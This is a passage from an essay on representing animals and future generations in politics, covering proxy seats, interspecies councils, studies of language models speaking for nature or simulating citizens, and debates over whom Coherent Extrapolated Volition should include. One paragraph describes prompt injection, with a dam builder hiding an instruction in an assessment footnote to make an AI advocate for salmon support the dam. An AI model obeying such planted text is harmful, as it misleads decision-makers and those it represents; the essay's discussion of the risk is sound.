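| The Planetary Democrats | All EU voters, with a second vote | Outsiders whom environmental groups nominate | 80 advisory seats, later 400 with power over relations between species |

### Ten proxies in a chamber of 100

Suppose a parliament has 90 ordinary members and ten proxies for animals, everybody votes, and a bill needs 51 votes to pass. A bill then needs 41 ordinary votes if all ten proxies support it, and 51 if they all oppose it. The proxies therefore decide the result only when between 41 and 50 ordinary members support the bill. A government with 55 loyal ordinary members can pass its bills without them.

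Suppose the bill would license the dam in the imaginary valley, with 48 ordinary members in favour and 42 against. If all ten proxies vote against it, the bill fails by 52 votes to 48. If a party friendly to the builder captures five of the proxy seats, the bill passes by 53 to 47. The table gives the number of ordinary votes a bill needs in each case, assuming that captured proxies always vote against the honest ones.

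| Proxy seats | Bill that honest proxies support | Bill that honest proxies oppose |
|---|---|---|
| None (90 members) | 46 | 46 |
| Ten honest | 41 | 51 |
| Five honest, five captured | 46 | 46 |
| Four honest, six captured | 47 | 45 |

A party that captures half the reserved seats cancels the proxies' effect. If it captures one more, animals are worse off than they would be with no proxies.

A party gains even more from capturing proxies if they can vote on every subject, as in Dobson's design. Suppose the five honest proxies abstain on a tax bill unrelated to animals, while the five captured ones vote with their party. The bill passes 48 to 47, even though ordinary members opposed it 47 to 43. The party has then used seats meant for animals to gain control of taxation.

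Motoarcă's limit on subjects would prevent this, but proxies who vote only on animal welfare would have little to trade for other members' support. Ekeli notes that proxies could trade votes, giving way on issues they think minor to win support on those they think vital. For example, ten proxies might back a budget in return for protecting a river. Such bargains could be the proxies' main source of influence, since few bills are close enough for ten votes to decide them.

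An outsider could not tell from an even split alone whether someone had captured half the proxies or the proxies honestly disagreed. The reservoir would harm salmon but might suit ducks, so proxies who care about both could divide five to five. Justice Everywhere describes such conflicts as pervasive once animals have a place in politics.

### Checking the proxies

Vink considered ways to keep animals' proxies honest and found none sufficient. Parliament could require evidence of concern, such as work in an animal shelter, and exclude butchers and livestock farmers. But an insincere candidate can volunteer at a shelter, and there is little evidence that vets, for instance, care more about animals than farmers do. Such rules also exclude people for their opinions as well as for bad motives, which was Ekeli's objection to Dobson's electorate.

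Proxies elected by the public would have a reason to please people. Limiting them to a single term would reduce that pressure, but then nobody could punish them for neglecting animals. A review committee would need honest members, and somebody would have to choose those members too. Judges are more independent, but a court that decided whether a proxy had voted well for pigs would be making political judgements.

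Vink wants near certainty that a corrupt proxy could do no damage, but no human parliament offers its voters that certainty. A fairer test is whether animals would do better with imperfect proxies than with none, and the figures for six captured seats show that they might not. In *Realizing Interspecies Democracy* (Donaldson, Vink and Gagnon, 2026), Vink argues for changes to the law, while Donaldson still wants animals to have a formal part in political institutions.

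### Goodin's alternative

In *Enfranchising the Earth, and its Alternatives* (1996), Robert Goodin argued that nature's interests could enter politics only if sympathetic citizens and legislators adopted those interests as part of their own. A voter who cares about salmon, for example, counts the salmon's losses when choosing a party, so parliament does not need to create a special seat for salmon.

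Goodin knew that James Mill had used this idea in the nineteenth century to argue that women did not need the vote because their fathers and husbands already looked after their interests. He accepted that such arrangements were deeply wrong for people who could speak for themselves, but saw no other way to represent nature. Vink objects that Goodin gave up on the alternatives too quickly. People would have to adopt the interests of many animals they want to eat.

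Goodin also explained how people might come to take on the interests of others. Someone who expects to defend a decision in public will ask in advance, "How would I justify this to X?" This seems right about human critics, but salmon cannot ask a legislator to justify a dam, so the legislator has no reason to prepare an answer unless someone is likely to ask on their behalf. Goodin's mechanism therefore needs at least one persistent critic present at the debate, though that critic need not have a decisive vote. Ekeli similarly thinks the arguments and information of Dobson's proxies would matter more in debate than their numbers.

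### The Dutch Party for the Animals

Dutch voters have put such critics in parliament without reserved seats. In 2006 the Party for the Animals became the first party devoted mainly to animals to enter a national parliament. By 2010 it held two of the 150 seats in the House of Representatives and one of 75 in the Senate. It won six House seats in 2021 and three in both 2023 and October 2025. The party also won a seat in the European Parliament in June 2024, according to its *EU elections* (2024).

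Electoral rules explain part of this success. A party needs only about 0.67% of the national vote to win a seat in the Dutch House. In the same 2024 election, Germany applied no minimum share, and a German animal party won a European seat. The 5% threshold for national elections has kept that party out of the German parliament. Lowering such thresholds would be a simple version of Magaña's second proposal and would give nobody an extra vote.

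Three members can decide a vote in the House only if 73, 74 or 75 of the other 147 support the bill, so the party has to work mainly by influencing others. The Dutch political scientist Simon Otjes studied the party's early years and found that other parties paid more attention to animal issues in parliament after it arrived. Goodin's account would predict this, although speeches about animals do not necessarily improve their lives.

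A government can easily deflect such a critic, as an exchange from 2010 shows. The government planned to create 500 police posts to deal with cruelty to animals, while cutting €19 million from the agencies that enforced welfare rules on farms. Niko Koffeman, the party's senator, asked whether the new officers would help farm animals as well as pets. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, replied, "I am prime minister of all animals", and the debate soon turned to jokes.

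The party came close to a major change in the law in 2011, when the House passed its bill to ban slaughter without stunning, including Jewish and Muslim ritual slaughter. The Senate rejected the bill in 2012. Members of larger parties had been willing to restrict a practice of religious minorities while leaving most of the meat industry alone. Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Duan fear that proxies who depend on the majority will do the same.

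The party's voters can remove it if they think it serves animals badly, but they can also leave it over taxes or defence. It lost half its House seats in 2023, though animals needed representation as much as before. Reserved seats would protect animals' representation from such swings but make it harder for voters to remove a proxy who had stopped serving animals.

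## Asking people and language models to speak for the voiceless

Every plan to reserve seats for animals or future generations depends on finding people who can speak well for them. Researchers and officials have tried this on a small scale by asking volunteers to speak as people of the future or as fish. More recently, they have asked language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to do the same.

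Such trials can show three different things: whether a proxy changes the decision, whether it sounds convincing, and whether it is right about what is good for those it speaks for. Suppose a volunteer speaks for the salmon at the hearing on the imaginary dam. The volunteer has changed the decision if the board refuses a licence it would otherwise have granted, and has sounded convincing if the board members leave feeling that they have heard from a salmon. The volunteer could do both and still be wrong about what is good for salmon. Only evidence about salmon can show whether the volunteer is right.

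### Japan's imaginary future generations

Future Design is a Japanese research programme associated with the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo. In its main method, called the imaginary future generation, some people in a discussion play the role of those who will live later and argue for their interests. Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues tested the idea on students at Kochi University of Technology in *Negotiating with the future* (2016).

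The students sat in groups of three, and five groups formed a chain. Each group had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and agree on how to share it. The first group could take 3,600 yen (A) or 2,700 yen (B). Taking A cut both sums by 900 yen for the next group, while taking B left them unchanged. Each group would get 2,700 yen if they all took B, but if they all took A, the first would get 3,600 yen and the fifth nothing.

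In seven of the twelve chains, one member of each group drew a card with an instruction to negotiate on behalf of later groups. This person still took a share of their own group's money, so doing the job well cost them about 300 yen. Groups with such a member chose B 21 times out of 35, or 60%. Groups in the other five chains chose it 7 times out of 25, or 28%.

The gap is large, but the groups in a chain were not independent, because each could see the earlier choices on a whiteboard and inherited their consequences. Counting whole chains is safer, but leaves only twelve observations. Of the 792 ways to pick five chains out of the twelve, only 26 have seven or fewer sustainable choices in total. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though the result rests on few cases.

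The representatives also influenced the other members of their groups, about 54% of whom ended up favouring B, compared with 28% of people in groups without a representative. The effect was clearest in groups with at least one member whom a questionnaire did not class as prosocial (generally concerned for others). None of the nine such groups without a representative chose B, while 13 of the 21 with one did. When all three members were prosocial, the representative made no clear difference. This supports the view that Goodin's internal debate works better when a critic is present.

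Of the 33 representatives whose final opinion the researchers could identify, ten favoured A, which hurt the groups they were speaking for.

The experiment measured whether a speaker changed the decision. It could not test whether people can work out what later generations need, because the players had a chart showing exactly what each choice would cost the groups after them, whereas a commissioner for future generations has no such chart. Kamijo and colleagues add that Japanese students may have played the part to please the professors instructing them, and that one voice in three is a large share. They call for replications in countries with weaker social hierarchies, such as Australia. Researchers in the programme have since reported favourable results from further experiments and workshops, but much of the evidence they cite is their own.

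The town of Yahaba in northern Japan tried the method on a real plan. *Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations* (Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues, 2017) presents it as a first attempt. Some groups of residents planned for 2060 as themselves, and others planned as people living in that year. The groups then negotiated a joint set of measures, which included many of the future groups' priorities.

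Yahaba shows that ordinary residents are willing to speak for the people of 2060 and that others will bargain with them. But without a similar town that planned in the usual way, we can't tell how much this changed the measures. The residents who spoke for 2060 also drew on what they valued in the 2010s, and the people who live in Yahaba in 2060 may want something else.

### Interspecies councils in Britain

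In an interspecies council, each person speaks as an animal, a plant or a natural feature such as a river. Phoebe Tickell developed the method at her organisation Moral Imaginations. The Interspecies Council's *Bringing the voice of nature into decision-making* traces the method to the Council of All Beings, a group exercise that the American environmental activist Joanna Macy helped devise.

In 2023 Moral Imaginations held a council on the River Roding, which flows through Essex and east London. Its government partners were Policy Lab, a civil service unit that tries out new methods, and the futures team at the environment department, Defra. According to Participedia's *Interspecies Council*, the 24 participants had professional or community links to the river and its governance. Policy Lab's *Using experimental methods to reimagine decision-making for the freshwater system, post 2043* (2024)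 presents the council as one of three experiments meant to broaden officials' ideas about managing fresh water after 2043, so it had no immediate decision to influence.

*A More-Than-Human Response to Land Use for England* (2025), by the campaign group Foodrise, describes a later, more narrowly targeted council as a response to Defra's public consultation on how England should use its land. Foodrise thought the consultation document treated nature only as a provider of services to people. In Foodrise's *More Than Human*, the council's organiser asks who in government is for the curlew and the barn owl if Defra is not. The council discussed five parts of the consultation, including the scale of land-use change and who should take part in decisions over land.

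Responding to a public consultation on the curlew's behalf neatly avoids the problem of authorisation, because anyone may respond and no one has to appoint the curlew's speaker. But it gives the curlew no more standing than any other respondent, and Defra's officials could agree with the response without acting on it.

The speakers are supposed to study a species' behaviour, its seasonal rhythms and what it depends on. In the newsletter *Learning Session 3*, repatterningcollective warns that those who do this badly fall back on assumptions and generic stories. It adds that a council produces conflicting perspectives, which someone must then translate into terms that decision-makers can use. That person has considerable power, since the species cannot object to the translation.

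In The Empathy Project's *What is an Interspecies Council?*, Tickell does not claim that the speakers are accurate. She says that research provides a scaffolding for imagination, and that the exercise is as much about the person in the role as about predicting what a cow would say. She argues that without the attempt, the cow's voice would be completely absent. This is a fair defence of the council as a way to change how people think, but a weaker one if officials treat what the speakers say as evidence about cows.

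A person speaking for another being can stray far from that being's interests. At a council in the Norwegian village of Oppdal, a participant speaking as a birch worried that there was "too much of me", according to Enviweb's *'I'm worried there's too much of me,' says a birch* (2026). If a birch has any interests, they presumably lie in growing and setting seed, so it would be odd for it to want fewer birches. An ecologist, however, might well think that birches are crowding out other plants. The speaker seems to have represented the landscape, or a conservationist's view of it, rather than the birch.

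Other organisers assign the roles differently. In the Organisms Parliament, a German theatre project, visitors join one of seven groups of species, and each group picks two organisms to represent. In a French scheme, members of a "micro-parliament" each receive a species, research it in the field, and work out proposals with elected officials. The choice of species can tilt the result. A council for the imaginary valley would show more support for the reservoir if it included ducks than if it included only river fish.

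Both schemes appear in a survey of European experiments by DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies. Though sympathetic to such experiments, DemocracyNext concludes that role-play may help people see beyond their own position but makes too many assumptions about other forms of life to support decisions by itself. It also warns that people could use role-play to claim to speak for nature while arguing for what they already wanted.

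Designers have met the same danger with animal personas, which are invented profiles of a typical chicken or frog that a design team consults. *Understanding the Needs of Nonhuman Stakeholders in Design Process* (Yanlıç and Coşkun, 2024) reviews 30 papers on such methods and reports researchers' warnings that a persona can harm animals when people use it to justify their own decisions. A persona also depends heavily on whom the designers ask. One team learned about frogs from amphibian biologists, while another learned about chickens from farmers, who know their birds well but have a financial interest in how chickens are kept.

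Councils could at least test whether these role-plays change anything. The World Economic Forum's *Why local governments are tuning in to nature's voices in public consultations* describes a citizens' assembly on the river Dyle in Mechelen, Belgium. Members first deliberated as themselves, then each received a plant, bird or other animal to represent and took a boat trip to prepare for the role. The assembly produced 15 principles, one of which was to rewild 30% of the riverbanks. Organisers of such an assembly could separate the effect of the role from that of the boat trip by recording each member's views before and after, and giving half the members only the boat trip. *Volunteers became salmon, deer and earthworms* (Eveleigh, 2026) reports that volunteers in Somerset who spoke as these animals are now planning changes to their landscape over 30 years, which offers a rare chance to check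 later whether the salmon did better.

### An assistant for the Tagus estuary

Language models can also speak for beings that cannot. In *Exploring a biocentric LLM-based assistant in environmental decision-making*, Felix, Correia and Pedroso-Roussado (2026) trained a model on ecological data about the Tagus estuary, near Lisbon, to be a biocentric assistant, which puts living things in general first. They compared it with an anthropocentric assistant, which puts people first. Participants chose a site for an imaginary university campus with the help of one or the other.

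The biocentric assistant did not significantly change which site people chose, but it led them to give reasons that focused more on environmental effects. *Can AI Speak for Nature?*, from the researchers' institute, ITI, takes this as a sign that an AI speaking for nature can influence how people decide even when the outcome stays the same.

A less hopeful reading is that people who have just heard a lot about mudflats will tend to mention them when asked to explain a choice, whether or not the mudflats affected it. A planning authority that still builds on the same site, but adds a paragraph on wading birds, may only have become better at defending itself. Nobody could hold Felix and colleagues' participants to the reasons they gave, but written reasons such as those councils must give for their decisions on the Whanganui can matter later, because a court or an auditor can hold officials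 to them.

The experiment compared two assistants with opposite instructions, so it did not test which one understood the estuary better. A third assistant with false data about the estuary would have been useful. If it had changed people's reasons just as much, the ecological training would have contributed nothing to the effect.

In *OceanChat*, Pataranutaporn, Doudkin and Maes (2025) found a clearer effect on what people said they would do. They gave 900 people either ordinary scientific information, a story told by an animated sea creature, or a live conversation with the creature. The conversation did most to increase people's stated intention to behave sustainably, but had little effect on their support for climate policy. The creatures were a beluga whale, a jellyfish and a seahorse, and the whale aroused the strongest feelings. That should worry anyone who wants a fair hearing for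 all species, since people's warmth towards a beluga is no reason to think its interests matter more than a seahorse's.

### Fifteen researchers and a talking koala

Sounding convincing is also difficult. In *Probing More-Than-Human Representation in Crisis Resilience Planning*, Tran, Tirado Cortes and colleagues (2026) brought together 15 researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology, to plan for a bushfire. The participants questioned a voice assistant that played a koala, and then a version that appeared as a koala in a virtual-reality headset. The koala's instructions drew on interviews with specialists.

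Several participants could not accept the koala as a koala because it had an American accent and talked like a chatbot. They found it more like a teacher than an advocate, who they thought would ask questions and challenge people's assumptions. It also disrupted the meeting by becoming the centre of the conversation. A polite human proxy would have let people talk to one another, but they hesitated to do so while the assistant spoke because it was always listening.

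Participants also doubted that one koala could represent a population, let alone the other species in a fire, and suggested using several koalas with different experiences. One feared turning animals into "Disney characters". Others asked where the koala's information came from and how anyone could check it. Some thought a ranger or narrator might suit some settings better. A ranger can separate survey findings from guesses, and can be fired for making things up.

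Tran and colleagues studied how researchers reacted to a speaker, and researchers are probably harder to charm than the public. A better voice would remove the complaint about the accent, but it would not make the statements about koalas more accurate, and it would make errors harder to notice.

Belgium's Bosland national park already has an AI avatar, which draws on satellite maps of habitats, policy documents and news clippings to argue for the park's biodiversity. Unlike the clippings, which people write, the maps give the avatar evidence that a volunteer in an interspecies council lacks.

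Anyone who can get text into a language model that speaks for the voiceless may be able to change what it says. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies this danger in AI-assisted political discussions. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads, for example to play up one side or suppress another. A dam builder could hide an instruction to support the dam in a footnote of a long environmental assessment. A volunteer speaking for the salmon might get bored reading the assessment, but would not obey the footnote.

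### Models that stand in for people

Researchers can compare a model that imitates people with real people's answers, but they have no such answers from koalas. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave language models the profiles of 640 invented South Koreans, balanced by age, sex, education and region. They asked these personas eight questions about environmental and family policy and compared the answers with national surveys.

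With the main model, GPT-6-sol, the share of personas choosing a position differed from the real share by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups, and by 31 points on the overall results. Guessing an even split on all eight questions would have been off by only 9 points. The personas agreed with each other far more than the public did. On one question about work and family, all of them chose the same side, while the public split 61 to 39.

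When the survey showed one group favouring a position more than another, the personas got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. None of the six models tested got the direction right in most comparisons, and their average gaps ranged from 23 to 31 points. Adding a life story to a persona's age, sex, education and region did not improve its answers.

Jang and colleagues then let the personas debate in groups of six. Two other language models, acting as judges, rated the debates as respectful, and the personas increasingly responded to one another's points. Between 35% and 50% of the personas changed sides. But the groups ended up with nearly the same positions when the researchers stopped the personas from seeing one another's contributions, so much of the apparent persuasion did not depend on what the other personas said. When the researchers built personas from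 the records of 498 real people in a 2017 poll on two nuclear reactors, the models failed to match either the panel's starting opinions or how those opinions later changed.

This is the best evidence that what sounds convincing can still be wrong. An official who read only the transcripts would have had little reason to doubt them. Jang and colleagues suggest using such debates to bring out arguments, not to learn what a public thinks. The same advice would suit an AI that speaks for salmon. The AI might remind the licensing board about water temperature, which someone could then measure.

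Models do much better when they learn from a person's own choices. Gudiño-Rosero's thesis includes an experiment from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which volunteers chose between pairs of policies from a set of 67 in the two main candidates' programmes. He and his colleagues trained models on some of these choices and had them predict the rest. The first version of that study, from 2024, reported accuracy of 69% to 76%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models also beat a rule that assumed left-wing voters always wanted Lula's policies and right-wing voters always wanted Bolsonaro's. They predicted the choices of liberal and college-educated people more accurately than those of others, so a model with good average accuracy can still represent some people poorly.

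Like patient preference predictors, these models depend on answers from people who can speak. The Korean personas were based only on a description, and did badly. A model that plays a salmon or a person born in 2100 is even less reliable, because its description comes mostly from people who are neither, and no survey will ever reveal its mistakes. Its fluency is therefore no reason to trust it. This doesn't prove that such a model is 29 points wrong about salmon, since salmon may be easier to predict than Koreans, and their need for cold, oxygen-rich water is an established fact.

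### How models treat animals by default

A model's replies also reflect attitudes from its training, and researchers have begun to measure its attitudes towards animals. Arturs Kanepajs and colleagues built AnimalHarmBench, a benchmark published in 2025, from 1,850 questions collected from Reddit and 2,500 generated questions about 50 kinds of animal. Other language models judged whether each reply was likely to increase or decrease harm to animals. Scores differed significantly between models and between kinds of animal.

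Another 2025 benchmark, SpeciesismBench, tests for speciesism, or discrimination based on species. Monika Jotautaitė and colleagues gave models 1,003 statements and asked whether each was speciesist and whether it was morally acceptable. The models reliably recognised speciesist statements but rarely condemned them. They expressed slightly less speciesism than people did on a standard questionnaire, but in direct trade-offs they chose to save one human over several animals more often than people did. When asked for written arguments, the models often justified harming farm animals but refused to justify harming other animals.

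Developers have replaced the models in these tests, so the scores go out of date quickly. The pattern is more likely to last, because models learn from human writing, in which eating chickens is normal and eating dogs is, in many countries, considered outrageous. A model that advises a ministry on hen welfare could reflect these attitudes in its advice without anyone asking it to.

An instruction to speak as a hen might override the habit. The opinions the model gave would then come largely from whoever wrote the instruction, and an egg producer would write a very different instruction from an animal rights group. The benchmarks can't show which portrayal of the hen is right, because they measure a model's attitudes against a moral standard that the researchers chose. A model could get a perfect score by condemning every farm and still give the wrong answer about whether hens would rather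 have a perch or more straw.

### Listening to the animals themselves

Recordings offer an alternative to human descriptions. Animals in the Room, a project in the DemocracyNext survey, uses scientific data on elephant communication to bring elephants into discussions more directly. The strongest results so far concern simpler messages. In 2022 Elodie Briefer and colleagues published an analysis of 7,414 calls from 411 pigs, recorded between birth and slaughter. A neural network correctly classified a pig's situation as good or bad from the sound about 92% of the time.

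The researchers first had to label situations as good or bad. They counted suckling and reunions as good, and castration and being crushed by the mother as bad, which few people would dispute. The network learned to reproduce those labels, so it could alert a farmer to suffering in a barn at night, when no one is watching, but it could not show that people had misjudged a whole category of experience.

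Calls also concern the present. A pig can squeal because a pen is too hot, and a tag on a salmon can show that it turned back at a weir. Neither animal can comment on a plan for next year, or say how much heat it would tolerate for more space. Choice tests, which sanctuaries could run, provide some of this information, since an animal that crosses a hot yard to reach its companions shows that it will tolerate the heat to be with them. People not yet born have no calls, movements or choices to record.

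Fitzgerald (2025), in *Can bioethics bray?*, suggests how to share a decision with an animal that cannot discuss it. Making a decision involves imagining possible futures, comparing them, and asking what matters to those taking part. Animals may be unable to tell anyone about imagined futures, but things matter to them within their *Umwelt*, the world as their senses present it. On this approach, people would do most of the imagining and check it against the animal's behaviour. A recording would help a proxy but not replace one. Even a far more capable AI than today's would still have to work out what the animal's present reactions imply about a future it has never experienced.

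### Moving, convincing and being right

The studies differ in which of the three results they measured:

| Study | Did the speaker move the decision? | Did the speaker sound convincing? | Was the speaker right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamijo and colleagues | Yes: 60% chose the sustainable option, against 28% | Not measured directly | Not tested, because the chart gave the answer |
| Felix and colleagues | No significant change, but the reasons changed | Not the main question | Not tested |
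| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | Moved stated intentions; little effect on policy support | Yes, the whale most of all | Not tested |
| Tran and colleagues | Not tested | Often not | Not tested |
| Jang and colleagues | Personas changed sides, mostly without needing one another | Yes, to AI judges | No: 29 points out, for people |
| Gudiño-Rosero | Not tested | Not tested | Usually: 69% to 76%, for people |
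| Briefer and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | About 92%, against human labels of pigs' situations |

Only the last three rows compare a model's output with an independent answer, and none involves a speaker taking an animal's side in a decision. The British councils did not measure any of the three in a way that allows comparison.

A fairly cheap experiment could test how well proxies predict what animals prefer. A sanctuary could run choice tests with its hens and keep the results secret while an interspecies council, a language model, a poultry farmer and a welfare scientist each predicted what the hens chose. An outsider would then score the predictions. If the council did no better than people who had spent the day reading about hens without role-playing, the role-play would have added feeling but no knowledge of what hens prefer.

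The nearest equivalent for future people is to test proxies on the past. Researchers could train a model only on text written before 1990, ask it to speak for the people of 2020, and compare its answers with surveys from that year. They could score old official forecasts in the same way. A proxy that failed this test would have little claim to speak for the people of 2060, while passing would justify some trust, although people's values may change more in the next 30 years than they did in the last 30.

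## Coherent extrapolated volition and the beings it leaves out

Most of the language models in these trials spoke for one being at a time. Some writers on AI have imagined a far more capable system that would work out what everybody wants, combine the results into a single aim and act on it. The best-known such proposal is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), by the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). Under CEV, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would do what people would agree on wanting if they knew more and had thought for longer. It would consult only human wishes, so the fate of animals would depend on how much people turned out to care about them.

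Nobody has built such a system. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which gives Yudkowsky's later account, presents CEV as the ideal aim for designers who could make an AI pursue any aim they chose, but warns against trying it with the first such AI. Developers today use methods that have nothing to do with CEV, as *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient* points out. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, for example, lists animal welfare as one of many values for the model to weigh. CEV is still worth studying here because Yudkowsky had to specify whose wishes the AI would combine, and to defend leaving the others out.

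### How the AI would extrapolate wishes

Yudkowsky distinguishes what people decide from their volition, which is roughly what they would want on better information and reflection. The AI would model people's minds, change the models in four ways, and see what they then wanted. The people themselves would stay as they were. The four changes are:

- Knowing more. A man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a Fred who knew this would ask for B.
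- Thinking faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week's thought.
- Being more the person one wishes to be. Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI should not count it as part of his volition.
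- Having grown up farther together. People change by living and arguing with one another, so the AI would model that too.

The process must also meet with the person's own approval, in that it should count only the desires they would want it to count.

In the imaginary valley, one resident might support the dam because the builder promised that a fish ladder would save the salmon. If the ladder would not work, her model would include that fact and might predict that she would oppose the dam if she knew it. Her neighbour has never cared about fish, and his model might predict that he still would not care if he knew everything about salmon.

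Yudkowsky uses "distance" for the gap between a present wish and an extrapolated one. A person would readily agree with a wish at a short distance if someone explained it, but would find one at a long distance incomprehensible. He suggested giving distant wishes more force when they are against something than when they are for something new. If people's remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, that may be a reason to stop anyone destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everybody's life with them. Later in the same text, he had second thoughts about building this rule in from the start.

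### What coherence means

The AI would act only where extrapolated wishes cohere, meaning that many people's wishes strongly agree and few people strongly disagree. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want to stop an AI from turning them into paperclips, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the first and not interfere with the second. People who disagree about pepperoni may also disagree about whether to kill pigs, in which case the AI would not act to protect the pigs.

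Coherence depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, not only on how many people hold them. Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak and confused one held by 60%. If no wishes cohered at all, the AI should shut down safely rather than invent an answer.

Yudkowsky also meant CEV only as a starting point. Early on, the AI would ask what people would want to replace it with. If the majority's extrapolated volition favoured giving chimpanzees a kind of citizenship, the next version of the system could count their wishes too. Before any of this took effect, a person he calls the Last Judge might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

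### A base of living humans

The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose wishes the AI would model and combine. In Arbital's version, it contains every human alive at the time, including young children and isolated peoples who have never heard of AI. The woman with dementia is in the base, but the salmon and the people of the next century are not.

Every human being would then be an informal proxy for animals. Goodin thought that nature's interests could enter politics only if people adopted them as their own. CEV relies on the same idea but idealises the people, which might make them better proxies. Someone who knew exactly what a hen feels in a cage might no longer want cheap eggs, and Yudkowsky lists keeping chimpanzees in cages among the practices that people may one day regard as crimes. But knowing more makes people better proxies only if they care about what they learn. *I used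 to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient* gives an 80% chance that something like CEV would be good for animals, and a 50% chance that today's methods would be, if they worked. These are the personal guesses of a writer who cares about animals.

### Three replies about mammals

Arbital considers why the base should not include all mammals, and gives three replies.

The programmers could be wrong to think that mammals matter in this way, and including mammals in the base from the start could make that mistake permanent. If the programmers are right, nearly everyone would come to agree after enough thought, and the AI would then act on that agreement.

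A person can also care about animals' welfare without wanting to adopt their wishes. Arbital has a scenario in which the extrapolated wishes of animals outvote those of humans and lead to a world where today's animals become god-emperors who rule over other, suffering animals. Someone who wants pigs to live well has no reason to want that outcome. Proxies for patients face a similar choice between doing what is best for the patient (the best-interests standard) and deciding as the patient would have (substituted judgement).

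The last reply concerns fairness between people. Some people care about animals and others may not, even after extrapolation. The programmers have no particular reason to side with the people who care, and those people can use their own share of influence to protect animals.

Arbital admits that the first two replies, taken alone, would also justify leaving out most humans. The programmers could say that including the rest of humanity might be a mistake, or that strangers' extrapolated wishes might contain something horrible, and so extrapolate only their own. The case for leaving out other beings must therefore rest mainly on the reply about fairness.

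Arbital's proposal also includes a safeguard in case most people are selfish at heart. For example, 90% of humanity, even when idealised, might accept a world in which they could create artificial people and hurt them. The AI would separately extrapolate the wishes of those who contributed to the project and let them accept or reject the result. If they rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore everyone else's welfare if given unchecked power.

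With such a check available, the programmers could try a base that included animals first and fall back on humans if the result was terrible. Arbital raises this possibility and answers that animals are not sponsoring the project, cannot let it go ahead, and will not get angry if left out. This explains why the programmers could get away with excluding animals, but it has no bearing on what anyone owes them.

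### Five people who care and 95 who do not

A simple calculation shows when the reply about fairness would protect animals. Suppose a base has 100 people, and the AI adds up how strongly they feel for and against a proposal. This is cruder than anything Yudkowsky describes, but it allows a committed minority to win, as he wants. Five people support a proposal that would help animals, each at strength 100, so their side has 500 points.

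| The other 95 people | Points for | Points against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All oppose at strength 1 | 500 | 95 | Animals win |
| All oppose at strength 10 | 500 | 950 | Animals lose |
| 60 are indifferent and 35 oppose at strength 10 | 500 | 350 | Animals win |

With all 95 opposed, the animals win only if the opponents' feeling averages less than about 5.3 points, roughly one nineteenth of what each supporter feels.

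Arbital predicts something like the first row, because few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide for them. This is plausible for farming, since most people would lose little from a ban on slaughter if the AI could make meat without animals. It is less plausible for wild animals. *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient* identifies the harder conflict as between people's wish for nature to exist and the suffering of the animals living in it. Many people love wild places as they are, and their opposition to changing them might well be at strength 10.

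Suppose that each person has 100 points to spend on all the questions the AI will settle. In the first row, the five supporters win but have no points left for other questions, while each of their opponents has 99. According to Arbital, it is reasonable for people who want something to spend their own points on it. But a baby's parents do not have to spend theirs on protecting it, because the baby is in the base and has points of its own.

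### Habryka's argument from cooperation

The post *Moral Alignment* argues that AI should aim directly at the good of all sentient beings, because an AI that followed human values might ignore farm animals and shrimp. In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that people who object to basing an AI's goals on human values confuse morality with game theory, the study of how people act when the outcome depends on what others do.

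Habryka argues that membership in the base depends on who has to cooperate, not on who matters. Ideally, each person would want the AI to follow only their own values. Since nobody can get this without a fight, people need an agreement, and "one share for each living human" is a simple one that everyone can recognise as fair. Game theorists call such an obvious point of agreement a Schelling point. People don't need an agreement with animals, because animals cannot build a rival AI or obstruct this one. People who care about animals will bring that concern into the base.

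Another participant described what might happen if vegans insisted on including animals, ancestor worshippers on including the dead, and others on including future generations. The groups would not agree, and the most powerful people would take what they wanted.

One critic of Habryka's reasoning objected that if the base consists of those whose cooperation the builders need, it should give most weight to heads of state and the staff of AI companies, because most of the world's eight billion people have little more power to stop an AI project than a cow does. Habryka answered that a simple principle is easier to check and to agree on, and that haggling over unequal shares could start a race to build the AI first. A commenter on Arbital's page doubted that any of the options is simple enough to settle the matter, since people could argue for equal weight for everyone alive, for everyone who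 has ever lived, or for every creature whose wishes the AI could extrapolate.

Young children also pose a difficulty for the argument from cooperation, since they have no bargaining power either. Arbital includes them partly because ignoring powerless living people seems unkind, and partly because their relatives might take offence. The first reason is moral, and applies to animals if they matter at all. The second is about cooperation, but vegans might also take offence if animals were left out. There are far fewer vegans than parents, so the two cases differ in degree.

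Julian Bradshaw, another participant, objected that the wrong beings might be making the decision. He thought that in a society where only a quarter of the thinking, feeling beings were human, it would be clearly wrong for the AI to treat the other three quarters as a secondary concern. Habryka was willing to leave the treatment of animals to a superintelligence running CEV because he thought it would be much better able to answer the question. Bradshaw replied that by then it might be too late, because the humans whose volition the AI was extrapolating would decide whether to include anyone else.

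Excluding animals or including them could be a lasting mistake, since humans might never vote to admit them, and animals, once admitted, might never let humans remove them. Habryka seems right that an agreement among people is more urgent, because a fight over the first superintelligence could be disastrous for animals too. But his argument is about who can appoint the proxies, and it doesn't show that eight billion human proxies will represent animals faithfully.

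### Moret's Sentientist CEV

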